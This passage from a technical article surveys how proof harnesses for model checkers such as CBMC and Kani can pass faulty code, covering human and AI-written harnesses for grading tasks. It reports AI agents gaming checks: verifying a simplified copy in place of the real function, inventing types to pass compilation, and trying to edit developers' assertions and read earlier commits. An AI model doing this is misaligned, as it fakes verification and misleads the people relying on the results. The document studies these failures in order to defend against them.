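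Function contracts do the same thing without a handwritten stub. Kolyakov and colleagues explain that a verified contract can replace a function's body when the model checker examines its callers. The model checker assumes the `requires` clause in the function's own proof and asserts it at each call. It does the reverse for the `ensures` clause, so the caller's proof can rely on the result.

The callers' proofs have their own harnesses. If the harness for `blend` assumes that all pixels are below 128, its proof succeeds too, and the obligation moves to the callers of `blend`. The obligation can keep moving up the call chain until it reaches the point where data enters the program. The developer also has to find every call, including calls through function pointers, and make sure that executions reach it. AutoSOUP automates part of this search.

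### When there are no callers

A stand-alone function written for a grading task usually has no callers, so the claim that every caller satisfies the assumptions is vacuously true, whatever the assumptions are. A harness with contradictory assumptions passes any code for the same reason.

The task statement has to take the callers' place. If the grader writes the permitted inputs as a function `task_allows`, the model checker can compare them with the harness's assumptions:

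```rust
#[kani::proof]
fn assumptions_follow_from_task() {
    let a: u8 = kani::any();
    let b: u8 = kani::any();
    kani::assume(task_allows(a, b));
    assert!(harness_allows(a, b));
}
```

This is the condition R ⟹ A from earlier, with `task_allows` for R and `harness_allows` for A. Kani reports a counterexample if the task allows every pair, and the proof succeeds if the task allows only percentages. The proof would also succeed if `task_allows` were false for every input, so the harness needs a cover statement after the assumption.

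When a submission has several functions that call each other, the AI model under test may have written contracts for the helper functions. The grader can ignore those contracts by checking the entry function with the helpers' real code included. If that makes the formula too large, the grader has to check each helper's contract both in the helper's own proof and at every call.

### What each check needs and what it can miss

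| Check | Needs | Cost | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded bugs | A correct reference solution and a set of faults | One model checker run per fault, plus time to study survivors | Exclusions that hide none of the seeded faults |
| Valid inputs | Inputs that the task clearly allows | An ordinary test, or one run with cover statements | Exclusions that affect none of the listed inputs, and missing assertions |
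| Callers or task statement | All the calling code, or the permitted range written as code | One proof per caller, or a single proof for the range | Restrictions outside the stated assumptions, and missing assertions |

Seeding bugs is the only one of these checks that tests the whole setup, including the assertions and the model checker's options. It is usually quick. In Groce and colleagues' experiments, the median time to expose a fault was about half a second, although a few altered programs took hours.

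Comparing the assumptions with the task statement is the only check that doesn't depend on somebody choosing good examples. For example, the function that panics only on input 1023 might have a harness that assumes `x != 1023`. Seeded bugs and valid inputs reveal the exclusion only if somebody happens to pick that number. The model checker finds it immediately when it makes the comparison, because 1023 is the only value that the task allows and the harness excludes.

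That advantage disappears if the exclusion is in a generator, for example one that replaces 1023 with 0. The grader would then have to check that, for every permitted value, some choice makes the generator produce it. A formula like the ones above can't express that combination of "every" and "some". For such restrictions, the grader has to replay inputs and seed bugs, or read the generator.

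## What is known about harnesses written by people

Engineers have written thousands of CBMC and Kani harnesses for open-source projects, and researchers have since reviewed many of them. In the largest survey, they found outright mistakes in fewer than 2% of the harnesses. But when researchers put 11 known vulnerabilities back into code that already had expert-written harnesses, the harnesses missed six.

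### A survey of 24 projects

Kolyakov and colleagues started with 1,602 candidate repositories, removed copies, tutorials and benchmarks to leave 457, and picked 12 CBMC projects and 12 Kani projects from those. They preferred popular and mature projects, so the sample is probably better than average. The CBMC sample is also fairly narrow, since ten of the 12 projects are Amazon libraries or parts of FreeRTOS.

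The survey counted verification artifacts, each of which is a harness together with the source files, settings and contracts it runs with. Commit histories showed signs of AI assistance in only three projects, covering about 5% of the artifacts. The survey therefore mostly describes human work, although people don't always record their use of AI.

| | CBMC | Kani | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 1,320 | 685 | 2,005 |
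| With input preconditions | 79% | 33% | 63% |
| With stubs or contracts in place of functions | 45% | 5% | 31% |
| With explicit loop bounds | 69% | 25% | 54% |
| Median line coverage | 100% | 96% | 98% |

The median harness has seven lines and one precondition. The scripts that counted preconditions found none in 37% of harnesses, but they didn't look inside input generators, so some of these harnesses may still restrict their inputs.

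Kolyakov and colleagues also ran all 2,005 artifacts. Of these, 1,948 finished, and none of those reported a violated property (two failed unwinding assertions). One would expect this of harnesses that developers have already worked on until they pass. Developers notice and repair a harness that is too strict because it makes correct code fail, but mistakes that make a harness too lenient survive because a pass gives nobody a reason to look for them.

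The median run took 0.62 seconds, so repeating a proof with cover statements or seeded bugs is usually cheap.

### Specification errors in 35 harnesses

For the survey, one author examined the harnesses of three projects by hand, then used an AI system, GPT-6.1-sol, to classify the properties in the rest. It also flagged properties whose wording didn't seem to match their intended meaning, and the author reviewed each one.

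That review removes false alarms but can't find errors that the AI system missed, so the 35 faulty harnesses found across ten projects are best treated as a minimum. A second agent running the same AI system agreed with the first on 97% of classification decisions in two projects, but that comparison covered the property categories, not the search for errors. Two copies of one AI system may also miss the same things.

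In 24 of the 35, the property itself is wrong. This assertion comes from s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the TLS encryption protocol:

```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The author evidently wanted to join two bytes into a 16-bit number and compare it with the stored result. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the code compares only `lo` with the result and combines the answer with `hi << 8`. If `hi` is nonzero, the whole expression is nonzero, which C treats as true. With `hi = 1` and `lo = 0`, the stored result should be 256, but the assertion accepts any value.

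Eight harnesses have a different problem. In the survey's example, from the cryptography library mlkem-native, a contract should state that a function leaves an array unchanged under certain conditions. The contract saves a copy of the pointer to the array instead of its contents, so it compares the array with itself. Three other harnesses contain an assignment where the author needed an equality check.

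A grader that checks only for crashes and memory errors avoids all 24 of these mistakes, because the tool generates the properties. It can still have the kind of mistake found in the other 11 harnesses, where the restrictions or guards are wrong. Eight of those have an incorrect condition for the inputs that a proof should cover. The other three have contradictory or ineffective guards that leave assertions unreachable or vacuous.

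### An "or" that excludes every input

The Rust library x86_64, which gives programs access to processor features, has a harness with this mistake. In the survey's abbreviated form, the code is:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

`A` and `B` are two different addresses. The assume statement is supposed to divide the addresses between a proof that expects a panic (`panic_mode` true) and one that expects none (`panic_mode` false).

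| Address | `addr != A` | `addr != B` | Joined by "or" | Joined by "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | false | true | true | false |
| B | true | false | true | false |
| any other | true | true | true | true |

No address equals both A and B, so with "or" the condition `p` is always true. In the non-panic proof, the assume statement then requires true to equal false, which discards every execution, and the proof passes vacuously. In the panic proof, the corresponding assume statement discards nothing, so the proof doesn't isolate the addresses that should panic. With "and", `p` would be false for A and B and true for all other addresses, so each proof would cover its own set of addresses.

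The line is easy to misread because "not A or not B" sounds reasonable in English. A bare cover statement after the assumption would have exposed the mistake in the non-panic proof.

Kolyakov and colleagues report in their discussion that 34 of the 35 faulty harnesses pass. In the passage about the examples, they mention 21 harnesses in four projects, all of which pass. The figures probably don't conflict, because the 21 match the total for the three kinds of error illustrated there: the copied pointer (8 harnesses), the operator precedence (5) and the wrong input condition (8). The one harness that didn't pass can't have exposed a fault in the code either, since no artifact in the survey reported a violated property.

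### High coverage and eight vacuous proofs

Of the 1,781 artifacts with coverage data, 45% run every statically reachable line, and only 124 run less than half. Kolyakov and colleagues looked for the reason in each of the 124:

| Reason for coverage below 50% | Artifacts |
|---|---|
| Fixed inputs or settings that leave other paths unexplored | 63 |
| Functions in the total that can't run, mostly one-line placeholders | 46 |
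| Contracts in place of functions, so the code below them never runs | 7 |
| Execution that ends before the intended assertions | 8 |

The eight artifacts in the last row are vacuous. They make up 6% of the low-coverage group and less than half a percent of all artifacts with coverage data. A harness can also run every line of a function without ever reaching its assertion, as with the `try_mean` that always returns an error. Nobody examined the high-coverage artifacts for this, so the true number of vacuous artifacts could be higher.

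A project can also have high coverage in each harness without having checked most of its code. The FreeRTOS-Plus-TCP harnesses can statically reach 85% of the project's functions, but they run at least one line in only 42%. Across projects, function coverage falls steeply as the code gets larger.

### Known vulnerabilities that expert harnesses missed

The error rate below 2% covers only harnesses whose text seems to differ from what the author meant. A harness that assumes every packet has a complete header may match its author's intention and still exclude the packets that cause a crash. Putting known faults back into the code can reveal that kind of mistake.

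Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Unit Proofing Framework for Code-level Verification*, did this with the engineers' own harnesses for FreeRTOS. They took 11 published memory-safety vulnerabilities, removed the input checks that had fixed them, and ran the existing harnesses. Five vulnerabilities came to light and six didn't, for these reasons:

- **Narrow inputs (three cases).** One of these vulnerabilities needs a packet with a truncated header, and the harness assumed that the header was always there.
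- **A weak stub (one case).** The code computes an out-of-bounds pointer and passes it to another function. The harness replaced that function with a stub that didn't check the pointer.
- **A disabled check (one case).** The fault was a division by zero, and the harness had switched off the check for it. The researchers couldn't tell why.
- **An outdated harness (one case).** Somebody had changed the function's signature without updating the harness, so CBMC no longer checked the function at all.

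The repaired harnesses exposed all 11 vulnerabilities. Repairing the outdated harness also exposed a new one, and CBMC's developers responded by changing the tool to treat calls to undefined functions as errors by default instead of warnings.

Eleven cases from one project are too few for a general miss rate. The study does show that over-constrained inputs were the most common reason for a miss, and that none of the six misses came from a lack of power in the model checker. (Amusuo is also a co-author of the survey, so these are not fully independent lines of evidence.)

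### Writing 73 harnesses by a fixed procedure

In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, the group then tested whether a stricter way of writing harnesses would do better. They wrote 73 harnesses for functions in the embedded operating systems FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT. One researcher chose 89 known defects and put them back into the code, while others wrote the harnesses without knowing what the defects were. The writers did know that each function had once been faulty, which may have made them more persistent than usual.

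The harness writers added input restrictions only to resolve violations that CBMC reported. They started each loop bound at 1 and raised it only where lines remained uncovered. A harness was complete when it terminated and covered every reachable line, and every violation had been explained.

| Result for the 89 defects | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by the harness as written | 66 |
| Found after raising a loop bound | 4 |
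| Found after raising the limit on string length | 1 |
| Found after including code from more source files | 3 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

As written, the harnesses found 74% of the defects. Wider limits exposed another 9%, if the scope of the included code counts as a limit.

The loop bounds that were too low show a weakness in using coverage to decide when a harness is finished. Four of the defects involved copying a string into a fixed-size buffer. A couple of iterations cover every line of the copying code, but the overflow happens only when the string is longer than the buffer. Coverage was already full, so the procedure didn't raise the bound. Unwinding assertions would normally have flagged such a low bound, but the procedure's completion criteria didn't require them to hold.

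In six of the ten memory failures, the researchers had to include another file to expose the defect, and the larger formula exceeded the available memory. Another two misses involved `sprintf`, a text-formatting function that CBMC doesn't support. Of the explained misses, only the one caused by the string-length limit came from a restriction on the input data, so deriving each restriction from a reported violation seems to avoid most over-constraint.

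The harnesses also revealed 19 previously unknown defects, including 12 out-of-bounds reads and five out-of-bounds writes. None was in FreeRTOS, probably because its engineers had already verified those functions. This is some evidence that the expert harnesses were effective, despite the vulnerabilities they missed.

The researchers' harnesses also covered more code than eight that FreeRTOS engineers had written for the same functions. The FreeRTOS harness that fixed the packet length at an invalid value covered only 10.76% of its code, so checking the coverage report would have revealed the problem.

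### What a handwritten harness costs

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* says in its summary that a harness took 87 minutes to write on average, but its results section gives an average of 82 minutes and a median of 72. The median harness verified 185 lines of C, and Amusuo and colleagues extrapolate from this to a rate of about 1,200 lines a day. By comparison, Amazon reported that a new engineer needed a month to verify 1,500 lines.

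The comparison somewhat favors the researchers. They timed only their last 21 harnesses, after writing 52 to gain experience, and they excluded the setup work for each operating system. Amazon's engineers were also proving more than memory safety. Difficult functions can take far longer than average. Resolving the reported violations for one 412-line function took more than four hours.

Writing harnesses for 200 grading tasks at 87 minutes each would take about 290 hours. A grading task is usually smaller than a network protocol handler, and its author can specify the function's signature, so one harness can work for every submission.

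### Amazon's harnesses under other tools

The most detailed review of expert harnesses covers aws-c-common, a C library with data structures that many Amazon products use. In a year-long project described in *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues moved all 169 of the library's CBMC harnesses to SeaHorn, another bounded model checker. They also moved 153 to KLEE, which explores a program path by path with symbols in place of concrete values.

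They describe seven mistakes, at least three of which had been there for two years or more.

| Mistake | Why it went unnoticed | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The validity condition for a byte buffer tests its length instead of its capacity | Other preconditions ensured that the buffer existed | A check for unreachable assertions, then letting memory allocation fail |
| A helper treats an empty string and an empty buffer as different | The harnesses never produced that combination | Letting memory allocation fail |
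| A check for overflow in multiplication tests addition | The harness allowed only two values for one argument | Removing that restriction |
| A guard has "and" where it needs "or" | No execution reached the assertions behind it | A check for unreachable assertions |
| A precondition describes the wrong kind of string | The condition was so weak that the strings met it anyway | Compiler warnings |
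| A stub deletes a table entry without lowering the entry count | The real function never ran | Using the real function |
| A test for zeroed memory has undefined behaviour | The build for CBMC replaced the function | Checking the code as compiled |

The multiplication harness shows how a restriction can hide a mistake in an assertion. The function multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns an error if the product doesn't fit. For the error case, the harness asserted that the sum of the two numbers would overflow, instead of their product. To save time, the harness also limited the first number to 0 or the largest 64-bit value. With 0, nothing overflows. With the largest value, the sum overflows whenever the product does, so the mistaken assertion holds.

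Removing the limit exposes the mistake. If both numbers are 2³², the product is 2⁶⁴, which is one too large for 64 bits, while the sum is 2³³. The function correctly returns an error and the assertion fails.

Amazon's engineers corrected the assertion by using CBMC's own operation for detecting multiplication overflow. But when the library is built for CBMC, its multiplication function also calls that operation. As Priya and colleagues point out, the repaired proof doesn't check any code that the library actually runs.

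The guard with "and" instead of "or", the reverse of the x86_64 mistake, is in a priority queue. It required an index to be both below and above a certain range, so the assertions behind it never ran. CBMC's coverage report listed the line as uncovered, but Priya and colleagues think people missed this because uncovered lines often have harmless explanations and coverage has no clear pass mark. Their own check tests whether an execution reaches each assertion. It gives a definite answer, although it produced some false warnings where the compiler had duplicated or removed code.

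Priya and colleagues say they found no new bugs in the library itself. But the undefined behaviour in the last row of the table is in library code, and they don't know whether it causes wrong results in production. Their report about the byte buffer led Amazon to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review found many more problems.

### What expertise buys

People without expertise in formal verification can write useful harnesses. Delmas and colleagues describe the early Kani harnesses for Hifitime, a Rust library for precise timekeeping. The library's author had no substantial experience with formal verification and wrote 11 harnesses that checked only for panics. They exposed eight categories of bugs that 78 existing tests had missed. For a function with simple arguments, a harness that allows every input is easy to write correctly.

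Experience matters more when the inputs are linked structures, when the code depends on functions that need stubs, or when the first run doesn't finish. The person writing the harness then has to restrict the inputs or simplify the surrounding code, which requires knowing which inputs and side effects occur in the real program. Experience also seems to save time, since comparable amounts of code took a month in one case and a day or two in another.

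It offers much less protection against a wrong operator or an assumption that seems obviously true. Amazon's engineers recommended code review and coverage reports, yet some of their mistakes lasted for years. A reachability check on each assertion would have caught the mistakes in the priority queue and the non-panic proof in x86_64. It would not have caught the FreeRTOS harness that assumed a complete packet header, because many executions still reached the code. Restoring the known vulnerability exposed that mistake, so a grader needs both kinds of check even for an expert's harness.

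## What is known about harnesses written by AI systems

AI systems can now write proof harnesses that compile almost every time. But in the two studies that measured it, the harnesses hid roughly a fifth to a quarter of known faults when nobody restricted or checked how the AI set up the inputs. In systems the same research groups built with outside checks, bad assumptions hid two of 60 faults in one study and none of 40 in the other.

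### Harnesses that compile

*HarnessLLM* (Wang, Liu and Huang, 2026) describes a system that turns a Rust library's existing tests into Kani harnesses. It splits each test into parts with one assertion each, removes the assertion, and replaces the constants with parameters. For example, a test that encodes a list containing one null value becomes a function that encodes a list containing any value. An AI system then writes a generator for each parameter, using the library's public constructors.

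HarnessLLM extracted 294 ways of calling the code from 494 tests in nine libraries, and produced a harness for each in an average of 145 seconds. Kani's built-in generator, Autoharness, produced harnesses for only 41% of them. It requires every parameter type to support `kani::any()`, and many user-defined types don't.

These success rates count harnesses that compile. The HarnessLLM harnesses did expose six real memory-safety bugs, but the rates don't show how many faults they would miss. An example from *HarnessLLM* shows how a generator can leave inputs out without anyone noticing. The type `Object` holds a list of numbers, and its constructor takes one number and a length:

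```rust
pub fn new(e: u32, sz: usize) -> Self {
    Object { obj: vec![e; sz] }
}
```

The expression `vec![e; sz]` makes a list of `sz` copies of `e`. The harness therefore only produces lists whose elements are all equal, although it looks unrestricted because the generator picks both arguments freely. It covers 2³² of the 2⁶⁴ possible two-element lists, or about one in four billion. That is fine if the library has no other way to build or change such a list. But if it also has a method that appends an element, the harness misses every fault that needs two different elements.

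A harness that compiles may not call the code it is meant to verify. Amusuo and colleagues compared AutoSOUP, their harness generator, with Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. They told Codex what a good harness should achieve but not how to choose inputs, stubs or loop bounds. Codex produced harnesses for 56 of 57 functions, but only 18 were valid, while AutoSOUP produced valid harnesses for 53. When Codex couldn't compile or verify the real function, it often wrote a simpler copy and verified that instead.

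Wang and colleagues ran into a similar problem when AI systems invented types and functions to get past compiler errors. HarnessLLM checks for these after every attempt and reports them to the AI system. A grader can do much the same by checking that the harness calls the submitted function and that the function's source hasn't changed.

### More verified checks on fewer lines

On one measure, Codex did better than AutoSOUP. The averages below cover each system's successful runs.

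| Average per harness | AutoSOUP | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in statically reachable functions | 126.1 | 132.5 |
| Lines that some execution runs | 108.8 | 57.8 |
| Checks inserted by CBMC | 382.4 | 468.3 |
| Checks reported as verified | 369.5 | 465.1 |

Codex's harnesses verified about 465 checks and AutoSOUP's about 370, although Codex's ran only about half as many lines. Amusuo and colleagues found that Codex often added restrictive assumptions, which kept executions out of much of the code. CBMC counts checks that no execution reaches as verified, so all the checks in that code passed.

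If the checks were spread evenly over the lines, about 204 of Codex's 468 checks would be in code that some execution reaches, compared with about 330 of AutoSOUP's 382. The totals probably differ because the two systems succeeded on different functions. A grader that rewards the number of verified checks would give the more restrictive harness a higher score, so it should count only the checks that some execution reaches.

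### A plausible range that hides a negative number

The assumptions that AI systems add often describe normal use of the code quite well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give an example from an Android sound driver. Simplified, the code is:

```c
if (value > 16)        /* value is a 64-bit long */
    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;         /* keeps only the low 32 bits */
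for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = ...;    /* items has 16 elements */
```

A user program can supply a negative `value` that passes the check at the top but still makes `n` larger than 16. For example, −4,294,967,279, which is −(2³² − 17), passes because it is below 16. Its low 32 bits are 17, so `n` becomes 17 and the loop writes to `items[16]`, one element past the end.

An AI system writing a harness for this code could reasonably conclude that `value` normally lies between 0 and 16, and restrict it to that range. The code is safe for all 17 of those values, but nearly a quarter of all 64-bit values cause the overflow, and the restriction excludes every one of them. An earlier AI-based filter and a manual review both missed this bug, probably because the check looks convincing. A cover statement for `value < 0` would reveal the restriction.

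Li and colleagues built EVIDENT to sort through the warnings that bug detectors produce for kernel code, most of which are false alarms. An AI system writes a harness around the suspicious line, and Frama-C/Eva then checks whether the reported error can happen. Eva is a static analyser, not a model checker. For each variable, it calculates a set of values guaranteed to include every value the variable can take. The set may also include values the variable never takes, so Eva sometimes raises false alarms. But if Eva rules an error out, the error can't happen on any input that the harness allows. An over-constrained harness can therefore cause Eva to miss faults, just as it can with a model checker.

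In one experiment, Li and colleagues let the AI system (GPT-5.5) choose the input values freely and didn't check the harnesses. EVIDENT then wrongly classified nine of 40 confirmed bugs as false alarms, eight of them because the harness restricted an input too tightly. Codex's assumptions hid a similar share of known vulnerabilities, 14 of 60.

### How AutoSOUP derives its assumptions

AutoSOUP automates the procedure that Amusuo's group followed by hand for its 73 harnesses. An ordinary program controls the process, which has three stages. The program gives the AI system (GPT-5.3-Codex) one small task at a time, such as finding the compiler settings for a file, and tests each answer before using it.

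The first stage decides how much code to include. AutoSOUP begins with the file that contains the function under test. The AI system writes a harness in which numbers can take any value of their type, and pointers lead to valid memory with arbitrary contents. It also writes stubs for functions outside the file, which return arbitrary numbers or valid pointers. AutoSOUP accepts the harness if it compiles, calls the right function and adds no further restrictions. If verification stays within the limits on time and memory, AutoSOUP can replace the stubs with the files that define the real functions. (A stub that always returns a valid pointer would hide a missing null check, so even this permissive start may exclude something.)

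The second stage raises the loop bounds, which all start at 1. AutoSOUP runs CBMC in coverage mode and looks for code containing checks that no execution reaches. The AI system decides whether the cause is a low loop bound, a build option or a stub that leaves out a side effect, and proposes a repair. AutoSOUP accepts the repair only if executions now reach the code and overall coverage hasn't dropped.

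A loop bound can be too low even when coverage is full, so the AI system also estimates how many iterations each loop needs before it could cause a memory error. For `process_record` and its ten-element buffer, the estimate is 11. AutoSOUP adopts the higher bound if verification still finishes in time.

The third stage adds assumptions. At this point the harness places few restrictions on inputs and stub return values, and CBMC reports many violations. For each violation, the AI system proposes a condition on an input or on a stub's return value that would remove it. AutoSOUP accepts the condition if the violation disappears, executions still reach the line where it was reported, and neither coverage nor the number of checks falls. This test rejects contradictory assumptions, but it wouldn't reject the assumption that both arguments of `mean` are below 128, because coverage stays full.

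To catch assumptions like that one, AutoSOUP searches the program for calls to the function. If the assumption is about a stub, AutoSOUP looks at the real function instead.

| What the search finds | What AutoSOUP does |
|---|---|
| Every caller meets the condition | Records the condition as an assumption |
| A caller breaks the condition without causing a memory error | Weakens the condition and checks it again |
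| A caller breaks the condition and causes a memory error | Reports the error |

In RIOT, one of the embedded operating systems in the study, AutoSOUP found a function that could write past the end of a buffer. The AI system proposed a limit on the length of the input, and CBMC no longer reported the violation. AutoSOUP then traced the input back to a public function that accepts text of any length and reported a memory error, which turned out to be a new vulnerability.

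The search for callers is less rigorous than the rest of the process because the AI system reads the code that leads to each call and judges whether the condition holds, without a solver to confirm it. AutoSOUP may also miss calls through function pointers. The search doesn't help with a stand-alone grading task, which has no callers.

AutoSOUP adds the assumption to the harness even when a caller violates it. The finished harness can therefore pass when the code is faulty, and the fault appears only in a separate list of errors. A grader that uses AutoSOUP has to read that list as well as CBMC's verdict.

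### Sixty recreated vulnerabilities

Amusuo and colleagues undid the fixes for 60 published vulnerabilities in Zephyr, RIOT and Contiki-NG to see which faults the harnesses expose. The table groups some of their categories.

| Outcome | AutoSOUP | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 40 | 17 |
| Missed because of inaccurate environment assumptions | 2 | 14 |
| Missed because verification ran out of time or memory | 1 | 17 |
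| Missed because the harness didn't compile or was invalid | 3 | 8 |
| Missed because of too little code or too few loop iterations | 4 | 2 |
| Missed because of limitations in CBMC | 4 | 1 |
| Not triggerable from within the project | 6 | 1 |

In the six cases in the last row, AutoSOUP reached the faulty line and worked out the condition for safety, but the surrounding code or default settings already guaranteed that condition. Whether these cases count as misses depends on whether other code might call the function.

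The large difference in bad assumptions suggests that the acceptance tests and the caller search work, but AutoSOUP spent 130 minutes and $3 on each harness, while Codex spent ten minutes and 80 cents. A coding agent with more time and instructions to examine callers might do better, as might a newer AI system. The 14 is also hard to reconcile with Codex's 18 valid harnesses, because the 14 and the 17 exposed vulnerabilities add up to 31, and no more than three functions contained two vulnerabilities each. Amusuo and colleagues must have used different criteria for the two counts, so the 14 is best treated as approximate.

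Their measurements after each stage show how much the final verdict depends on assumptions. CBMC verified about 71% of the checks after the loop-bound stage and 98.6% after the assumption stage. Restrictions on inputs and variables rose from almost none to 3.4 per harness.

Average coverage fell from 140 lines to 116 over the same stage, even though the acceptance test forbids a drop. The amount of code in the harnesses also shrank, so the two averages may come from different sets of functions. If they come from the same set, the assumptions are preventing the model checker from reaching some of the code.

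In AutoSOUP's evaluation, two AI systems with openly available weights completed fewer harnesses than GPT-5.3-Codex. GLM-5 completed 78% of 37 harnesses and MiniMax M2.5 completed 49%, compared with 93% for GPT-5.3-Codex in the main experiment. These figures measure only whether harnesses were generated successfully.

### Letting the type choose the range

EVIDENT doesn't let the AI system choose numerical inputs at all. The harness introduces each one with the same instruction:

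```c
x = abstract_value(x);
```

The AI system decides which variables need this treatment, and the C type of `x` determines the range. In the sound driver, `value` is a `long`, so it covers all 64-bit numbers, including negative ones. The AI system may still choose how objects and pointers connect, because the driver needs a valid data structure. But it can't zero a whole structure, since that could fix the values of fields it never looked at.

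Full-range inputs don't help if later lines in the harness undo them, or if executions stop too early. EVIDENT therefore checks three things before it relies on Eva's verdict:

- **The inputs keep their range.** One AI-written harness gave an index its full range, then returned early if the index was too large. The check compares the possible values right after initialisation with those just before the call.
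- **Executions reach the suspicious line.** In another harness, a structure had the wrong layout, so every execution ended in an invalid memory access before the line in question. Eva reported no error at that line because nothing reached it.
- **Executions don't bypass part of the reported data flow.** A third harness left a function pointer empty, and the driver used a fallback that skipped the reported code but still reached the suspicious line.

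The data flow comes from the detector that issued the original warning. It lists the places an untrusted value passes through before reaching the suspicious line, and the AI system can't change it. A grader without such a detector could instead use cover statements derived from the task statement.

Li and colleagues tested the full system and three relaxed versions on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs. All four used GPT-5.5.

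| Input values | Harness checks | Who decides | False alarms dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs missed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system's choice | none | Eva | 116 | 9 |
| Full range | none | Eva | 99 | 1 |
| Full range | all three | the AI system | 98 | 4 |
| Full range | all three | Eva | 102 | 0 |

Most of the improvement comes from the full-range inputs, which reduced the missed bugs from nine to one. The harness checks caught the remaining bug. When the AI system made the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs even though it had the same harnesses and Eva's results. In three of those cases it got C's integer arithmetic wrong.

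The full system also missed none of the 40 bugs with three other AI systems, although the weaker ones left more warnings undecided. With only 40 bugs, a system that misses 7% of bugs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of missing none. Li and colleagues also debugged their three checks on harnesses for the same 200 warnings, so results on new code could be worse. The checks can't detect a restriction that relates two inputs, such as `a > b`. They also depend on the AI system trying to do the job properly, which is less certain when the harness will grade code the AI system wrote.

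Full-range inputs cause more false alarms. EVIDENT kept 58 of the 160 false alarms, nine of them because the harness skipped a caller's check and allowed inputs that the real program rejects. In a grader, the same mistake would fail correct code, so the harness still needs any input restriction given in the task statement.

### Checking a stub against the real function

A stub that returns too narrow a range of values can hide a fault even when every input has its full range. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) uses CBMC itself to look for this problem. A coding agent running on GPT-6-luna writes harnesses for C functions that already contain assertions, and two guards check the harnesses.

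The soundness guard compares each stub with the function it replaces. A small program calls the real function with arbitrary arguments and asserts that the result satisfies the stub's restriction. If CBMC finds arguments that make the assertion fail, the stub excludes a result that the real function can return, and the agent has to loosen the restriction. For the stub that assumes `ret < 10`, this check would show whether the real `get_record_count` can return 10.

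The precision guard checks for the opposite mistake, a stub that allows behavior that is impossible in the real code. When CBMC reports a violation, the guard replays the input values on the real code. If the assertion doesn't fail there, the agent has to tighten the stub. When CBMC reports success, the tool checks that at least one execution reaches the end of the harness, and rejects the result as vacuous if none does.

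Their main example is a function that adds a small step to a counter. The step comes from another function, `toAdd`, which is supposed to make any 16-bit number positive and limit it to 10. This goes wrong for −32,768, which has no positive counterpart in 16 bits. It stays negative, `toAdd` returns −10, the counter goes down instead of up, and an assertion fails. The agent went through four stubs for `toAdd`:

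| The stub may return | CBMC's counterexample | On the real code |
|---|---|---|
| any 16-bit number | −67 for the input 0 | no failure |
| −10 to 10 | −4 for the input 0 | no failure |
| 0 to 10, or −10 | −10 for the input 0 | no failure |
| 0 to 10, or −10 if the input is −32,768 | −10 for the input −32,768 | the assertion fails |

All four stubs passed the soundness guard. A stub that returns only 0 to 10 would match what `toAdd` is supposed to do, and CBMC would then find no violation of the assertion, but the soundness guard would reject it because the real function can return −10.

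Shanmuganathan and colleagues also tried the agent on three historical bugs, two in the data-transfer tool curl and one in the library libuv. CBMC exposed all three with the agent's harnesses, and the precision guard prevented 11 false reports. On the corrected code, CBMC proved the libuv function safe but reached no conclusion for the two curl functions. These results show that the approach can work, but three cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss a fault.

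The soundness guard checks stubs but not the assumptions about inputs. Under its instructions, the agent may assume whatever real callers guarantee, and it must keep inputs small so that every loop stays within its bound. A limit on input size can hide a real fault, as the default string length of 20 did in the earlier study by Amusuo's group. The vacuity check wouldn't flag such a limit, because many executions still reach the end. In practice, the stubs handle only numerical arguments and return values, so the guard can't detect a missing side effect on memory.

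The agent sometimes went outside its task by trying to look at earlier commits and change the developers' assertions, and the researchers had to block both. They gave it read-only access to the project and a separate directory for its harness, and a grader should probably do the same.

### Checking preconditions with the solver

In *Agentic Model Checking*, Sun and colleagues describe BMC-Agent, which also uses the solver to check preconditions. An AI system writes a contract for each function and tightens it when CBMC reports a violation that seems impossible in practice. Before accepting a new condition, BMC-Agent uses the solver to look for an observed call that breaks it. This check is stricter than AutoSOUP's search, in which the AI system makes that judgment. But BMC-Agent applies the check only to conditions it adds later, so the check doesn't cover an overly strong precondition in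 the first draft.

Sun and colleagues ran BMC-Agent on 600 functions from VibeOS, an operating system written largely with AI. After repairs, 599 of the harnesses compiled. Over 611 rounds of tightening, BMC-Agent rejected 95 conditions that the AI system proposed. The count doesn't show how many of these would have hidden a fault. BMC-Agent ended up with 43 bug reports, and the researchers confirmed 21 of them, but nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

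A separate test on Linux drivers comes closer to measuring over-constraint. Each of its 29 tasks contains a reachable error. BMC-Agent with CBMC found 18 of the errors, left 11 tasks undecided, and declared no task safe. But the tasks came with a harness, so the test mostly covers the contracts and stubs that BMC-Agent added.

### AI-written and expert-written harnesses for FreeRTOS

Amusuo and colleagues also used AutoSOUP to write harnesses for 20 FreeRTOS functions that already had harnesses written by the project's engineers. The two sets covered similar amounts of code. The comparison shows how their assumptions differ, but not which set would miss more faults, because it didn't include known faults.

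| In all 20 harnesses | Experts | AutoSOUP |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that a pointer isn't null | 65 | 62 |
| Conditions that compare a value with a constant | 38 | 70 |
| Conditions that relate two values or pointers | 5 | 9 |
| Stubs | 76 | 44 |

AutoSOUP's harnesses contain 141 conditions, about 30% more than the 108 in the experts' harnesses. (Amusuo and colleagues report a 90% increase, which doesn't match their own counts.) The higher count doesn't mean that AutoSOUP restricts inputs more, because the experts often call the project's own setup functions, for example to open a network socket, and those calls limit the possible states without appearing as conditions. AutoSOUP's restrictions are easier to find and review.

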